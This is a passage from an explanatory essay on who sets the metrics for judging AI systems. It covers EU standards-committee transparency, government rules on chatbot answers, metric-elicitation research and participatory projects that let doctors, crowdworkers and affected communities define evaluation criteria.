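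Outsiders then have to infer the metric from the results. The campaign group Global Witness did this with job advertisements on Facebook that did not target either sex. In France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The Dutch human rights institute and the French equality regulator both concluded that the system discriminated. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision and argued that its algorithms are designed to show an advertisement to the people most interested in it.

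Both sides could be right about the numbers. The system may have been accurate if its objective was to predict who would be interested in an advertisement, but its results were discriminatory by the regulators' measure. The regulators could impose their measure because equality law already applied to job advertisements. But they acted only after a campaign group had spent its own money on an investigation, and such groups are much less likely to investigate a small lender or recruitment firm.

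A company could easily publish its metrics, its reasons for choosing them and its error tolerances without revealing much about how its model works. Applicants still could not veto those metrics, but a trade union or a journalist could challenge them before they had affected thousands of people.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the AI standards. Their members are national standards bodies, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter that opened an inquiry in September 2025, the European Ombudsman adds that the committee has to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.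 The consumer organisation BEUC had already argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that standards should not be used to define ethical values or fundamental rights.

The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. In a January 2025 report, the group had counted 143 committee members and classed 55% of them as working for companies or consultancies. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes public and ensure a better balance of interests.

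The Commission replied in February 2026 that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each person. A code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing who said what or whom they work for. The Commission maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for drafting and that it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as it fits the law. Seven Commission officials observe the committee without a vote.

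On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire showing that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This appears to contradict the Observatory's figure, but the difference may come from how consultants were counted, since a self-employed consultant could describe themselves as independent. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public can't check the figure. Publishing the experts' affiliations would resolve the discrepancy.

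The Commission defends industry's role mainly by arguing that standards need technical expertise and that companies will have to apply them. It also rejected copying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude every company that sells AI systems. These are sound reasons to let companies take part, but they don't justify keeping secret which companies do, because people can disclose an employer and keep their seat.

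### Whether a seat gives influence

The Commission has made real efforts to include other groups. It funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work, and all four follow the AI committee. The small businesses' organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management. The trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness, and consumer experts sit in every working group. About 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, including people from several nonprofits that work on children's rights, equality and AI safety.

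However, taking part doesn't guarantee influence. CEN and CENELEC (2026) published slides from an event at which the trade unions explained their difficulties. National standards bodies cast the votes, and the unions don't have enough experts to send one to each of the 34 bodies. According to the slides, only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part, and the unions' formal right to give an opinion has "limited teeth". The Commission gives the unions' confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not just AI. That is less than €11,000 for each of the 34 countries, which wouldn't pay for one full-time expert in most of them. A large technology company can pay several employees to attend every meeting for years.

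A company could influence a standard without weakening it, by pushing for a metric that its own product already does well on or for a test too expensive for smaller rivals. There is no published evidence that either has happened in the accuracy standard, but such evidence would be very hard to find if minutes and affiliations stay confidential.

### The Ombudsman's decision

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and announced her decision two days later. She found no maladministration, according to the summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. She also stressed the importance of transparency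 and suggested how the Commission could encourage more of it. Her office emphasised this part in the headline of its announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

There is good evidence that the Commission reviews the substance of standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials went through all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission also refused to accept an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as proof of good quality management under the Act, because "risk" has a different meaning in that standard. The committee therefore had to write its own standard, which became the first to appear in the Official Journal. Even after the Commission accepts a standard, the European Parliament and national governments can object to it.

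The Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have access to finished standards, but whether this extends to drafts and minutes remains an open legal question. The Commission argues that it does not, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. In an earlier letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had not taken a position on minutes and lists of participants.

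The Commission's distinction makes legal sense but protects the public poorly. By the time a standard has legal effect, the committee has already made its choices. Anyone in a member country who knows about the public enquiry can comment on a draft. But the draft shows only the chosen metric, not the alternatives that the committee rejected or who argued against them.

### Speeding up or taking over

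The Commission attributes the delays mostly to a shortage of technical experts. In October 2026 it proposed cutting the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The standards bodies are also changing their procedures. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes direct publication the normal route after a successful enquiry, with a formal vote only if the committee makes technical changes afterwards.

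Faster procedures help companies that are waiting for a standard, but they favour participants who already have staff at the meetings. A small organisation that notices a problem late would lose one of its last chances to persuade a national body to vote against the text. Small organisations also face a heavy workload. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 35 AI standards that the same committee is developing, and a charity would have trouble following even three of them.

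If the standards are late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption of conformity. The metrics would then be chosen by a body that answers to the European Parliament. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Its reluctance is understandable, since it would need the same scarce experts, many of whom work for the companies it regulates.

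### Governments that define a good answer

Some governments have gone beyond procedures and specified what an AI system should say. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under the first, "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers.

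The first principle is a goal hardly anyone would object to, but it isn't a metric, because the order contains no test questions or pass mark. In guidance from December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into contracts and to collect documents such as model cards, which describe how a developer built and tested a model. Officials therefore have wide discretion in deciding whether a model complies, and a vendor that loses its contract for failing to comply may have to pay for the model's removal.

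The principles can also conflict. The order gives "unconscious bias" as an example of an ideological concept that should not shape a model's answers, but psychologists study unconscious bias and disagree about how much it affects behaviour. A model that summarised their research accurately would be truthful, but an official might judge that it wasn't neutral. The order covers only government purchases, but a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model may give everyone the version that suits the government.

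In 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, including numerical ones. Companies use it for the safety assessment they submit when they register a public chatbot. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document set three main tests of a model's answers.

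| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers avoid the listed risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test stops a company from passing the second with a model that refuses every question. The government has therefore limited both how often a model may answer questions it should refuse and how often it may refuse questions it shouldn't. The questions a model should not refuse include some about China's political system and history, so a chatbot can't simply refuse to discuss these subjects.

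The list of 31 risks includes discrimination and violations of privacy, which most countries also try to prevent. For services such as medical advice, it also includes answers that seriously contradict scientific common sense. But it begins with content that violates "core socialist values", including content that incites people to subvert state power. A model could pass by repeating the official account of a historical event even when independent historians reject that account, so a precise pass rate could be based on incorrect ground truth.

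Even with these numbers set, the company still compiles the question banks, and an easy bank makes a high score less meaningful. A model can also pass by chance. If it would refuse only 93% of all such questions, it still has about a one in ten chance of reaching the 95% pass mark on a sample of 300. The regulator can run its own tests as well, which makes it riskier for a company to rely on an easy bank or a lucky sample.

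An international network of government AI institutes takes a less political approach. In 2026 it issued voluntary guidance on how to evaluate AI systems. Such guidance can make results easier to compare without giving any government control over the answers, but it can't stop a company from selling a system that performs badly.

### Where public bodies can set a number

A metric set by a vote in parliament has an authority that no company or benchmark maker can claim, and courts can enforce it. These advantages are weaker if the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy, because voters never had a chance to approve or reject the number that companies actually use. They are also weaker if the law defines truth so loosely that officials can favour the answers they like. Enforcement makes a bad metric more harmful, because developers can't drop it as they could a faulty benchmark.

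Public bodies seem to do best when the task is narrow and its labels don't depend on political opinion. NHS England's proposed pass mark for DERM applied to a single use, and officials could compare it with dermatologists' results. Critics could dispute the choice of metric, as NICE's committee in effect did, because both bodies had published their reasoning. The Commission could write common specifications in the same way for a few well-understood uses, starting with those where a wrong decision is hardest to reverse. Covering even a small share of high-risk systems would take years, and companies would keep choosing their own pass marks for the rest.

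## Finding out which metric a person holds

A company that sets its own metric could ask the people affected how bad each kind of error is, but few could answer with a number. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed ten people for *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022). All ten knew that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They found it easier to compare two systems and pick the one they would want their doctor to use.

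Metric elicitation uses a person's choices between pairs of classifiers to infer how much weight they give each type of error. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and proved that it needs few questions.

### From weights to a point on a curve

The basic version assumes that the person judges a system by a weighted sum:

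score = a × hits + b × correct rejections.

The formula leaves out misses and false alarms because they add no information. The test set has fixed numbers of melanomas and healthy moles, so each miss means one fewer hit and each false alarm means one fewer correct rejection. Only the ratio a/b matters, since doubling both weights doesn't change which system scores higher. This ratio is r, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss.

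Every system that developers could build from the data can be plotted on a graph, with hits on the horizontal axis and correct rejections on the vertical axis. A system that flags every mole is at one corner, with all the hits and no correct rejections, and a system that clears every mole is at the opposite corner. The other systems fill a rounded area between the two. The area has no dents, because choosing between any two systems at random gives results that fall, on average, on the straight line between them.

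The best systems lie on the upper edge of this area. Each flags every mole whose probability of melanoma is above some threshold, and changing the threshold moves the system along the edge. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and r determines its slope. If we slide that line outwards until it only just touches the area, the single point where they touch is the best system for that r. We can therefore find a person's r by finding which point on the edge they prefer.

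### An example with three questions

Suppose that a clinic tests one model on 5,000 moles, 100 of them melanomas, at eight thresholds.

| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Best if r is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | below 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 2 to 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 90 | 5 to 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 170 | 10 to 20 |
| 5 | 7 | 270 | 20 to 40 |
| 6 | 4 | 390 | 40 to 80 |
| 7 | 2 | 550 | 80 to 160 |
| 8 | 1 | 710 | above 160 |

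Each step down the table catches more melanomas, but at a rising price in false alarms. A program can find a doctor's favourite setting with three questions:

1. Setting 4 or 5? Setting 5 catches five more melanomas and adds 100 false alarms, or 20 for each melanoma. The doctor picks 5, so r is above 20.
2. Setting 6 or 7? Setting 7 adds 80 false alarms for each extra melanoma. The doctor picks 6, so r is below 80.
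3. Setting 5 or 6? Setting 6 adds 40 false alarms for each extra melanoma. The doctor picks 6, so r is between 40 and 80.

The doctor should use setting 6. The answers don't quite settle the earlier choice between systems A and B, where the break-even value of r is about 44. A clinic that only has to choose between A and B should ask the doctor to compare those two. Elicitation is more useful for a developer who wants to train a new model or compare dozens.

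### The number of questions and the effect of mistakes

The published algorithm uses more questions per round than this example. It divides the remaining range of weights into quarters, has the person compare the best systems at neighbouring points, and keeps the half of the range around the favourite. Each round takes four comparisons, or at most three in the version that *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) used with real people. The extra questions let the search work for any metric that rises to a single peak along the edge and then falls, which includes the F-score as well as weighted sums. To recover all the weights in a metric like the F-score, the program also has to search for the person's least favourite system.

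Each round halves the range, so the number of questions grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the width at which the search stops. Five rounds shrink the range to about 3% of its original width, and three or four more make it about ten times narrower again. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

The method also allows for wrong answers, but only when the two systems' scores differ by less than a fixed amount, called the noise level. For a doctor with an r of 44, the errors of setting 5 are as bad as 578 false alarms and those of setting 6 are as bad as 566. The doctor could easily pick the wrong setting, and the search would then put r between 20 and 40. That range misses 44, but setting 5 is almost as good for this doctor. In general, the error in the recovered weights is at most proportional to ε plus the square root of the noise level.

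This assumption excludes mistakes on easy questions, such as when a tired person misreads a chart. After such a mistake, the search discards the half of the range that contains the right answer and may never recover.

With a small dataset, the algorithm can recover the wrong weights even if the person answers every question correctly. Hiranandani and colleagues simulated people with 28 different sets of weights. On a dataset with 19,020 cases, the algorithm missed the true weights by more than about six degrees (the angle between the true and recovered weights on a graph) in 0% or 7% of the tests, depending on how they fitted the model. On a dataset with 569 breast cancer cases, it missed by that much in 7% or 43%. A small test set offers few distinct systems to compare, so the search can get stuck.

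### The first test with people

Ali and colleagues tested the algorithm on people aged 25 to 28, half of whom had no knowledge of machine learning. Their website showed two cancer-detection systems side by side, with a button under each marked "I prefer this one". A flow chart and a bar chart showed what would happen to 100 patients under each system. Participants first practised reading the charts and then answered the algorithm's questions. To check how well the recovered weights predicted their choices, the website then added 15 random comparisons without telling participants that the search had ended.

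| Participants | Weight on hits | Weight on correct rejections | r | Check questions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 31 | 87%, 100% |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 7 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 3 | 0.859 | 0.141 | 6.1 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.328 | 2.0 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.641 | 0.359 | 1.8 | 87% |

The highest values of r are very rough because the search narrows the weights in equal steps. When the weight on correct rejections is near zero, a small change in it changes r a lot. For the two people with an r of 31, the final range was about 20 to 63.

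The recovered weights predicted 91% of the check answers on average, but Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for comparison. The check questions were also fairly easy to predict. The researchers picked both systems at random from a small circle in the middle of the graph, so in about half of the pairs one system should be better on both measures. If a perfectly consistent person had an r of 7, plain accuracy would correctly predict about 80% of their choices, and a metric that counted only hits would predict about 95%. The study therefore shows that people can use the interface, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm found their exact weights.

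In the interviews, participants asked for information that the charts left out, including the stage of the cancer, the side effects of treatment, and the expense and distress of a false alarm. Because they had to guess these things, some of the variation in r may reflect different beliefs about what happens after a false alarm rather than different values.

### More classes, fairness and cautious answers

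With more than two categories, there are many more weights to find. A classifier for seven types of forest cover can make 42 kinds of mistake, since it can confuse each type with six others. Hiranandani's thesis uses a separate binary search for each unknown weight. When there are many categories, the search can be simplified by assuming that only the correct answers in each category matter, which leaves seven weights here. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds running costs and delays to the metric, but tests the method only on synthetic data.

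*Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) extends the method to systems that affect several groups. It finds how much a person cares about differences in error rates between groups, and how much accuracy they would give up to reduce them. The number of questions it needs grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) allows squared terms, so that a ten-point gap between groups can count four times as much as a five-point gap.

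The trade-off with accuracy is the most useful part. In an earlier experiment, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), 100 crowdworkers per scenario compared equally accurate algorithms. Their choices could show which definition of fairness they preferred, but not how much accuracy they would give up for it.

*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) applies the idea to classifiers that can name several possible answers when they are unsure. Suppose one classifier gives 80 correct single answers in 100 cases, while a more cautious one gives 65 correct single answers and 20 pairs that include the right answer. The two are equally good if such a pair is worth three quarters of a correct single answer, so a user's preference between them shows whether a pair is worth more or less than that to the user.

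### Larger studies with the public

Health researchers use a related method, the discrete choice experiment, with much larger groups. Each person chooses between a few invented options, and a statistical model estimates the weights behind the choices. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked 1,018 UK adults to choose between two screening programmes and no screening. The estimated weights imply that respondents considered one missed cancer about as bad as ten false alarms. The survey listed deaths separately, so this figure excludes any deaths that the missed cancers cause.

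That average describes few participants. Only about a quarter traded benefits against harms. About two-thirds focused on preventing deaths, and the model predicted that they would probably choose screening even if it brought only harms. An algorithm that assumes a weighted sum would still give each of these people a value of r, although many hardly seemed to weigh false alarms at all.

People also care about things that a confusion matrix doesn't measure. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 802 Australians eligible for screening. On the study's preference scale, being more accurate than all radiologists, rather than 75% of them, raised a program's value by 0.55, while replacing both human readers with AI lowered it by 1.15. So the average participant would not have accepted AI alone in return for the largest improvement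 in accuracy the survey offered. But opinions varied widely, with accuracy mattering most to 40% of participants and 42% strongly against AI.

### How the display affects the answer

Pearce and colleagues described accuracy only by comparison with radiologists, so that participants wouldn't need to understand recall and false alarm rates. The answers therefore can't show how people weigh misses against false alarms.

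Other choices about what to show people can push them towards one system. System B has a recall of 95% and a precision of 4.5%, so someone who sees only its recall will probably like it more than someone who sees only its precision. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people's impressions of a system's accuracy differed greatly depending on whether it made false positives or false negatives, even though its accuracy was the same.

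Examples can also mislead. Lopes de Souza and colleagues point out that users who see only cases where the single-answer classifier is right will always prefer it to the cautious one. Hiranandani found that rounding could make two different systems look identical when the charts showed results for 100 patients, and recommends using a larger number.

### Answers that change from day to day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answers on different days. In two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Six pairs of patients recurred across up to ten sessions over two weeks, in a different order each time.

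When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, participants in the larger study changed their answers at most 1% of the time. On controversial pairs, participants in both studies did so about 10–18% of the time. Few of these changes were slips, since people in the larger study used a "go back" button in less than 2% of cases. If each of the three answers in the clinic example had an independent 14% chance of changing, at least one would change 36% of the time.

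People changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult, which fits the assumption that mistakes happen when two options are nearly equal. But models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions made significantly different predictions. This suggests that some people's weights shifted, and asking more questions in a single session can't correct for that. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that designers should consider how variable people's answers are before using a method that picks each question based on earlier answers.

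Repeating the questions on another day would show whether a person's weights are stable, but many people may not have the patience. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), 22 people gave up before the end, after an average of 8.3 questions.

### Criteria that change during grading

People sometimes work out what they want only while judging. Shankar and colleagues observed this when they tested EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and selects the checks that best match those marks.

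Nine experienced practitioners each had up to 40 minutes with the tool. Most worked on 100 tweets from which a model had to extract up to three well-known people or things, ignoring hashtags. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most were.

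Some changes to the criteria come from learning. One participant had not considered whether the model could extract "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike until it came up in an output, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Changing "every" to "most" is more worrying, because the participants may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do. A developer could keep both versions of the criteria and regrade the early outputs to see whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier test.

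Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since new outputs can always raise new questions. Their study was too short to test this, and all the participants were developers. But if they are right, a metric someone chose last year may no longer match what they want from a new model.

### Whose metric to look for

Metric elicitation can't determine whom to ask. Hiranandani suggests a doctor for cancer diagnosis, and perhaps a group of ethicists for fairness. Whom we ask can matter more than the algorithm's precision. In the clinic example, the person with an r of 1.8 should choose setting 1, which misses 40 melanomas, while those with an r of 31 should choose setting 5, which misses seven.

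*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) found that evaluators with similar expertise had more similar preferences, which made those preferences easier to learn. But that doesn't justify asking only people with similar backgrounds, because it doesn't give them a better claim to decide.

If a clinic asks several people, it also needs a rule for combining their answers, and the choice of units matters, as it did for Ana and Ben. Averaging the weights of Ali and colleagues' ten participants gives an r of about 5.5, while averaging their values of r gives about 10.5. The clinic would choose setting 3 in one case and setting 4 in the other, and the two settings differ by eight missed melanomas.

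## Metrics written by experts, users and affected communities

Metric elicitation lets people set the weights in a formula that somebody else wrote. The people who compared cancer-detection systems, for example, couldn't add the side effects of treatment to the formula.

Other projects have given participants more to decide. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed 56 publications on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the people who wrote them. The projects differed greatly in what participants could decide, from how to present a system to what it should aim for. Whoever ran the project nearly always decided who counted as a stakeholder, what part each person played and whether the group had to agree.

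### Rating what a system produces

Participants have the least power when they only judge outputs. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) re-examines a two-year project, partly Mushkani's own, to make an image generator produce more inclusive pictures of public spaces. Thirty community organisations took part. Participants came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the developers trained the generator on the majority's choices. In a final test, people preferred the new generator's pictures more often than the old one's, but many answers were neutral.

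Mushkani objects to how the procedure handled neutral answers. A neutral answer might mean that two pictures are equally good, or that no picture can show whether a street feels safe. Training required a winner and a loser, so this information was of little use. People who see the pictures later can complain about one of them, but they have no way to get the six criteria reconsidered.

Mushkani accepts that any metric has to simplify. The simplification is acceptable if designers document it, keep a record of dissent and let the people affected revise it. The six criteria came from workshops, so they have a better claim to represent the participants than a list that developers wrote alone. That claim will weaken as the neighbourhoods change if nobody can update the criteria.

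### Choosing among metrics that researchers supplied

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked 837 American crowdworkers to judge software that predicts which job applicants an employer will hire. Each question listed ten applicants, with their race, expertise and whether the employer had hired them, next to the predictions of two invented models that disagreed about only two applicants. Each participant answered twenty questions by picking the model they thought was better. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to seven metrics.

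Four of the metrics measured correctness: accuracy, precision, recall and specificity, which is the share of rejected applicants whom the model correctly expected to be rejected. The other three measured fairness:

- Disparate impact compares how often the model recommends Black and White applicants.
- Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among applicants whom the employer did hire.
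- Counterfactual fairness, as the researchers defined it here, is the share of all applicants who have high expertise and get a recommendation.

Yokota and Nakao then sorted the participants into five groups with similar weights. The two largest groups contained 89% of the participants and showed no particular preference on fairness. The other 92 people fell into three groups with different preferences: 41 favoured equality of opportunity and counterfactual fairness, 29 gave both a low weight, and 22 favoured disparate impact. Averaging everyone's weights would have hidden the preference of those 22 people, so the researchers recommend looking for such minorities before combining answers.

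They also suggest explaining to people who give fairness little weight why it matters. This could help participants who had never thought about the issue. But the organisers could also use the explanation to talk people into the answer they were hoping for, so somebody independent should write it.

The participants did not represent American job seekers well, since 89% were White and 95% had built at least one machine-learning model. The two large groups are also hard to interpret. One favoured precision and gave little weight to specificity, while the other did the reverse, even though a false alarm lowers both metrics. When two metrics move together, twenty answers may be too few to tell which one a person cares about, so the method could have produced part of this division.

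A larger and more varied sample would fix some of this, but the questions would still limit what participants could say. The software in the scenario used applicants' race to make its predictions, and a participant who thought it shouldn't could only choose between two models that both used race.

### Models that vote on people's behalf

An older project let participants design the rule a system follows. 412 Food Rescue, an American nonprofit, sends volunteers to carry surplus food from donors to organisations that need it. The nearest recipient is often not the neediest, so somebody has to balance need against driving time. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe how they worked for a year with donors, volunteers, recipients and staff to build an algorithm for this decision.

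1. Each participant builds a small model that ranks possible recipients in the way that person would.
2. When a donation arrives, all the models rank the recipients, and a program combines the rankings with the Borda count.
3. The program gives its recommendations to the staff, with an explanation, and they make the decision.

Suppose that three models rank three possible recipients, and that a first place earns two points and a second place one.

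| | Volunteer's model | Staff member's model | Recipient's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter (nearest) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Food pantry | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| School (neediest) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The pantry wins, although two of the three models ranked somewhere else first. If the service had twice as many volunteers' models as recipients' models, the shelter would tie with the pantry. Someone therefore has to decide how many votes each group gets.

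Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on past donations. It shared food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. Participants trusted the algorithm and considered it fair. Building the models revealed inconsistencies in how managers made decisions. However, the comparison with dispatchers doesn't separate the effect of participation from that of using an algorithm. A single engineer who cared about equity might have achieved the same distribution, though participants might not have trusted the algorithm as much.

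Trust has practical value because even a fair objective does no good if people won't accept it. Lee and colleagues recount that Boston had software to schedule school start times in a way that would reduce racial disparities. The designers overlooked things that mattered to the community, and the city dropped the plan after people objected.

A model that votes on someone's behalf can also go out of date. Delgado and colleagues interviewed someone who described a project in which a participant's model would keep voting for an unspecified time, even if the participant's preferences changed. Even within two weeks, people sometimes changed their views on which patient should get a kidney. Participants could rebuild their models every year or so, but this would take more of their time.

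### Doctors who wrote a marking scheme

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests chatbots on 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians to write the marking criteria, and they wrote 48,562, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a chatbot's score on a conversation is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn. For example, the criteria might give 10 points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and deduct 8 for recommending rest. An answer that recommends both an ambulance and rest would earn 2 points out of 15, or 13%.

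The physicians decided what a good answer contains and how bad each mistake is. That gave them much more influence than the crowdworkers who chose between two models had. OpenAI kept control of the topics, how scores are averaged and the language model that checks answers against the criteria. It also uses the test to compare its products with its rivals'.

The company asked physicians and not patients. This is clearly right for questions such as whether chest pain needs an ambulance. Patients would have more to contribute on whether an answer is easy to follow at two in the morning, or whether a list of ten possible causes is more frightening than helpful.

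### Fairness criteria from people without AI training

One objection to asking the public is that people without technical training can't write a usable metric. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, tested this with 18 people who had never studied or worked on AI. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 German loan records, each with 20 facts about the borrower, to predict who is a good credit risk. The model was right 76% of the time.

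Each participant spent about 95 minutes on the task. They first explained in their own words what would make the model fair. A researcher then described eight existing fairness metrics as examples, and the participants used an on-screen tool to turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. They also set a threshold for how much unfairness they would accept. Finally, they saw whether the model met their criteria.

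| Type of criterion | Number of criteria | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| One existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new metric for the model's results | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model uses data | 18 | 12 |

So 32 of the 47 criteria went beyond a single ready-made metric. Even the people who used a ready-made metric often applied it to groups that experts tend to ignore. Only two of the 15 criteria in the first row concerned age or gender. One of the others required the model to recognise creditworthy unskilled workers as reliably as creditworthy people in other jobs. Three people independently came up with the false negative rate, here the share of good borrowers whom the model wrongly labels bad, although it wasn't among the eight examples.

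The participants averaged 89% on a test of fairness concepts afterwards, so the material wasn't too hard for them. But each had a researcher at hand, and the researchers had recruited them through a university.

The researcher's help also affected what people could express. The tool had no way to exclude a fact from the model's training or to limit the model's overall error rates. These two ideas seem to account for the 13 criteria, out of 47, that the researchers had to program by hand during the sessions. An online form would have forced those participants to choose something else, and nobody would have known what they wanted.

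A criterion can also fail to do what its author hopes. Ten of the criteria banned training the model on facts such as gender or telephone ownership. Such a ban is easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee equal results. The American health algorithm didn't use race and still underestimated how ill Black patients were. A participant who wanted equal results would need a different criterion. Others wanted the ban itself, because they thought a bank should not consider a person's gender, whatever the effect on approvals.

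Criteria can also conflict with each other. One participant required that changing a person's gender never change the prediction, and that men and women be equally likely to get a "good credit" label. Suppose the model approves everyone with savings above a certain amount, which 60% of the men and 50% of the women have. The model meets the first requirement but not the second. Most participants tolerated a gap of up to 20%, which can resolve small conflicts like this one. For larger ones, Luo and colleagues suggest that people could weight their criteria or rank them by priority.

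The participants changed the metric, but no bank took part and the model existed only for the study, so the change did not affect a working system.

### Communities that defined a good picture

Image generators often depict disabled people badly, for example by putting a blindfold on someone who is blind. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a metric that three disability organisations helped create. The organisations represent people with impaired vision in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States.

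1. Each organisation collects 400 real photographs that show its members as they want to be seen, and adds descriptions and themes such as education or employment.
2. The researchers take 100 of the descriptions and give each to three image generators, which produces 300 pictures.
3. One person from the organisation, the community lead, rates every picture from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).
4. A small language model that can process images learns to predict these ratings. The researchers call the result a Community Scorer.

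Photographs can show priorities that a checklist might miss. The Kenyan organisation for people with impaired vision wanted pictures of blind students with their hands correctly placed on their equipment, learning alongside sighted classmates. Its lead would rate such a picture highly even if the Braille device looked slightly wrong.

The researchers tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new pictures per community, which the same leads had rated. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well each scorer agreed with the lead. τ is the share of picture pairs that the two put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, 0.5 means they agree on three pairs out of four, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance.

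| Metric | Impaired vision, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between picture and prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore (a language model's rating of that match) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| The scorer's model before training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Each scorer trained on the leads' ratings did significantly better than the untrained model. Each also had a higher figure than LLaVAScore, the best of the standard metrics, but with so few pictures, none of the differences from LLaVAScore was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

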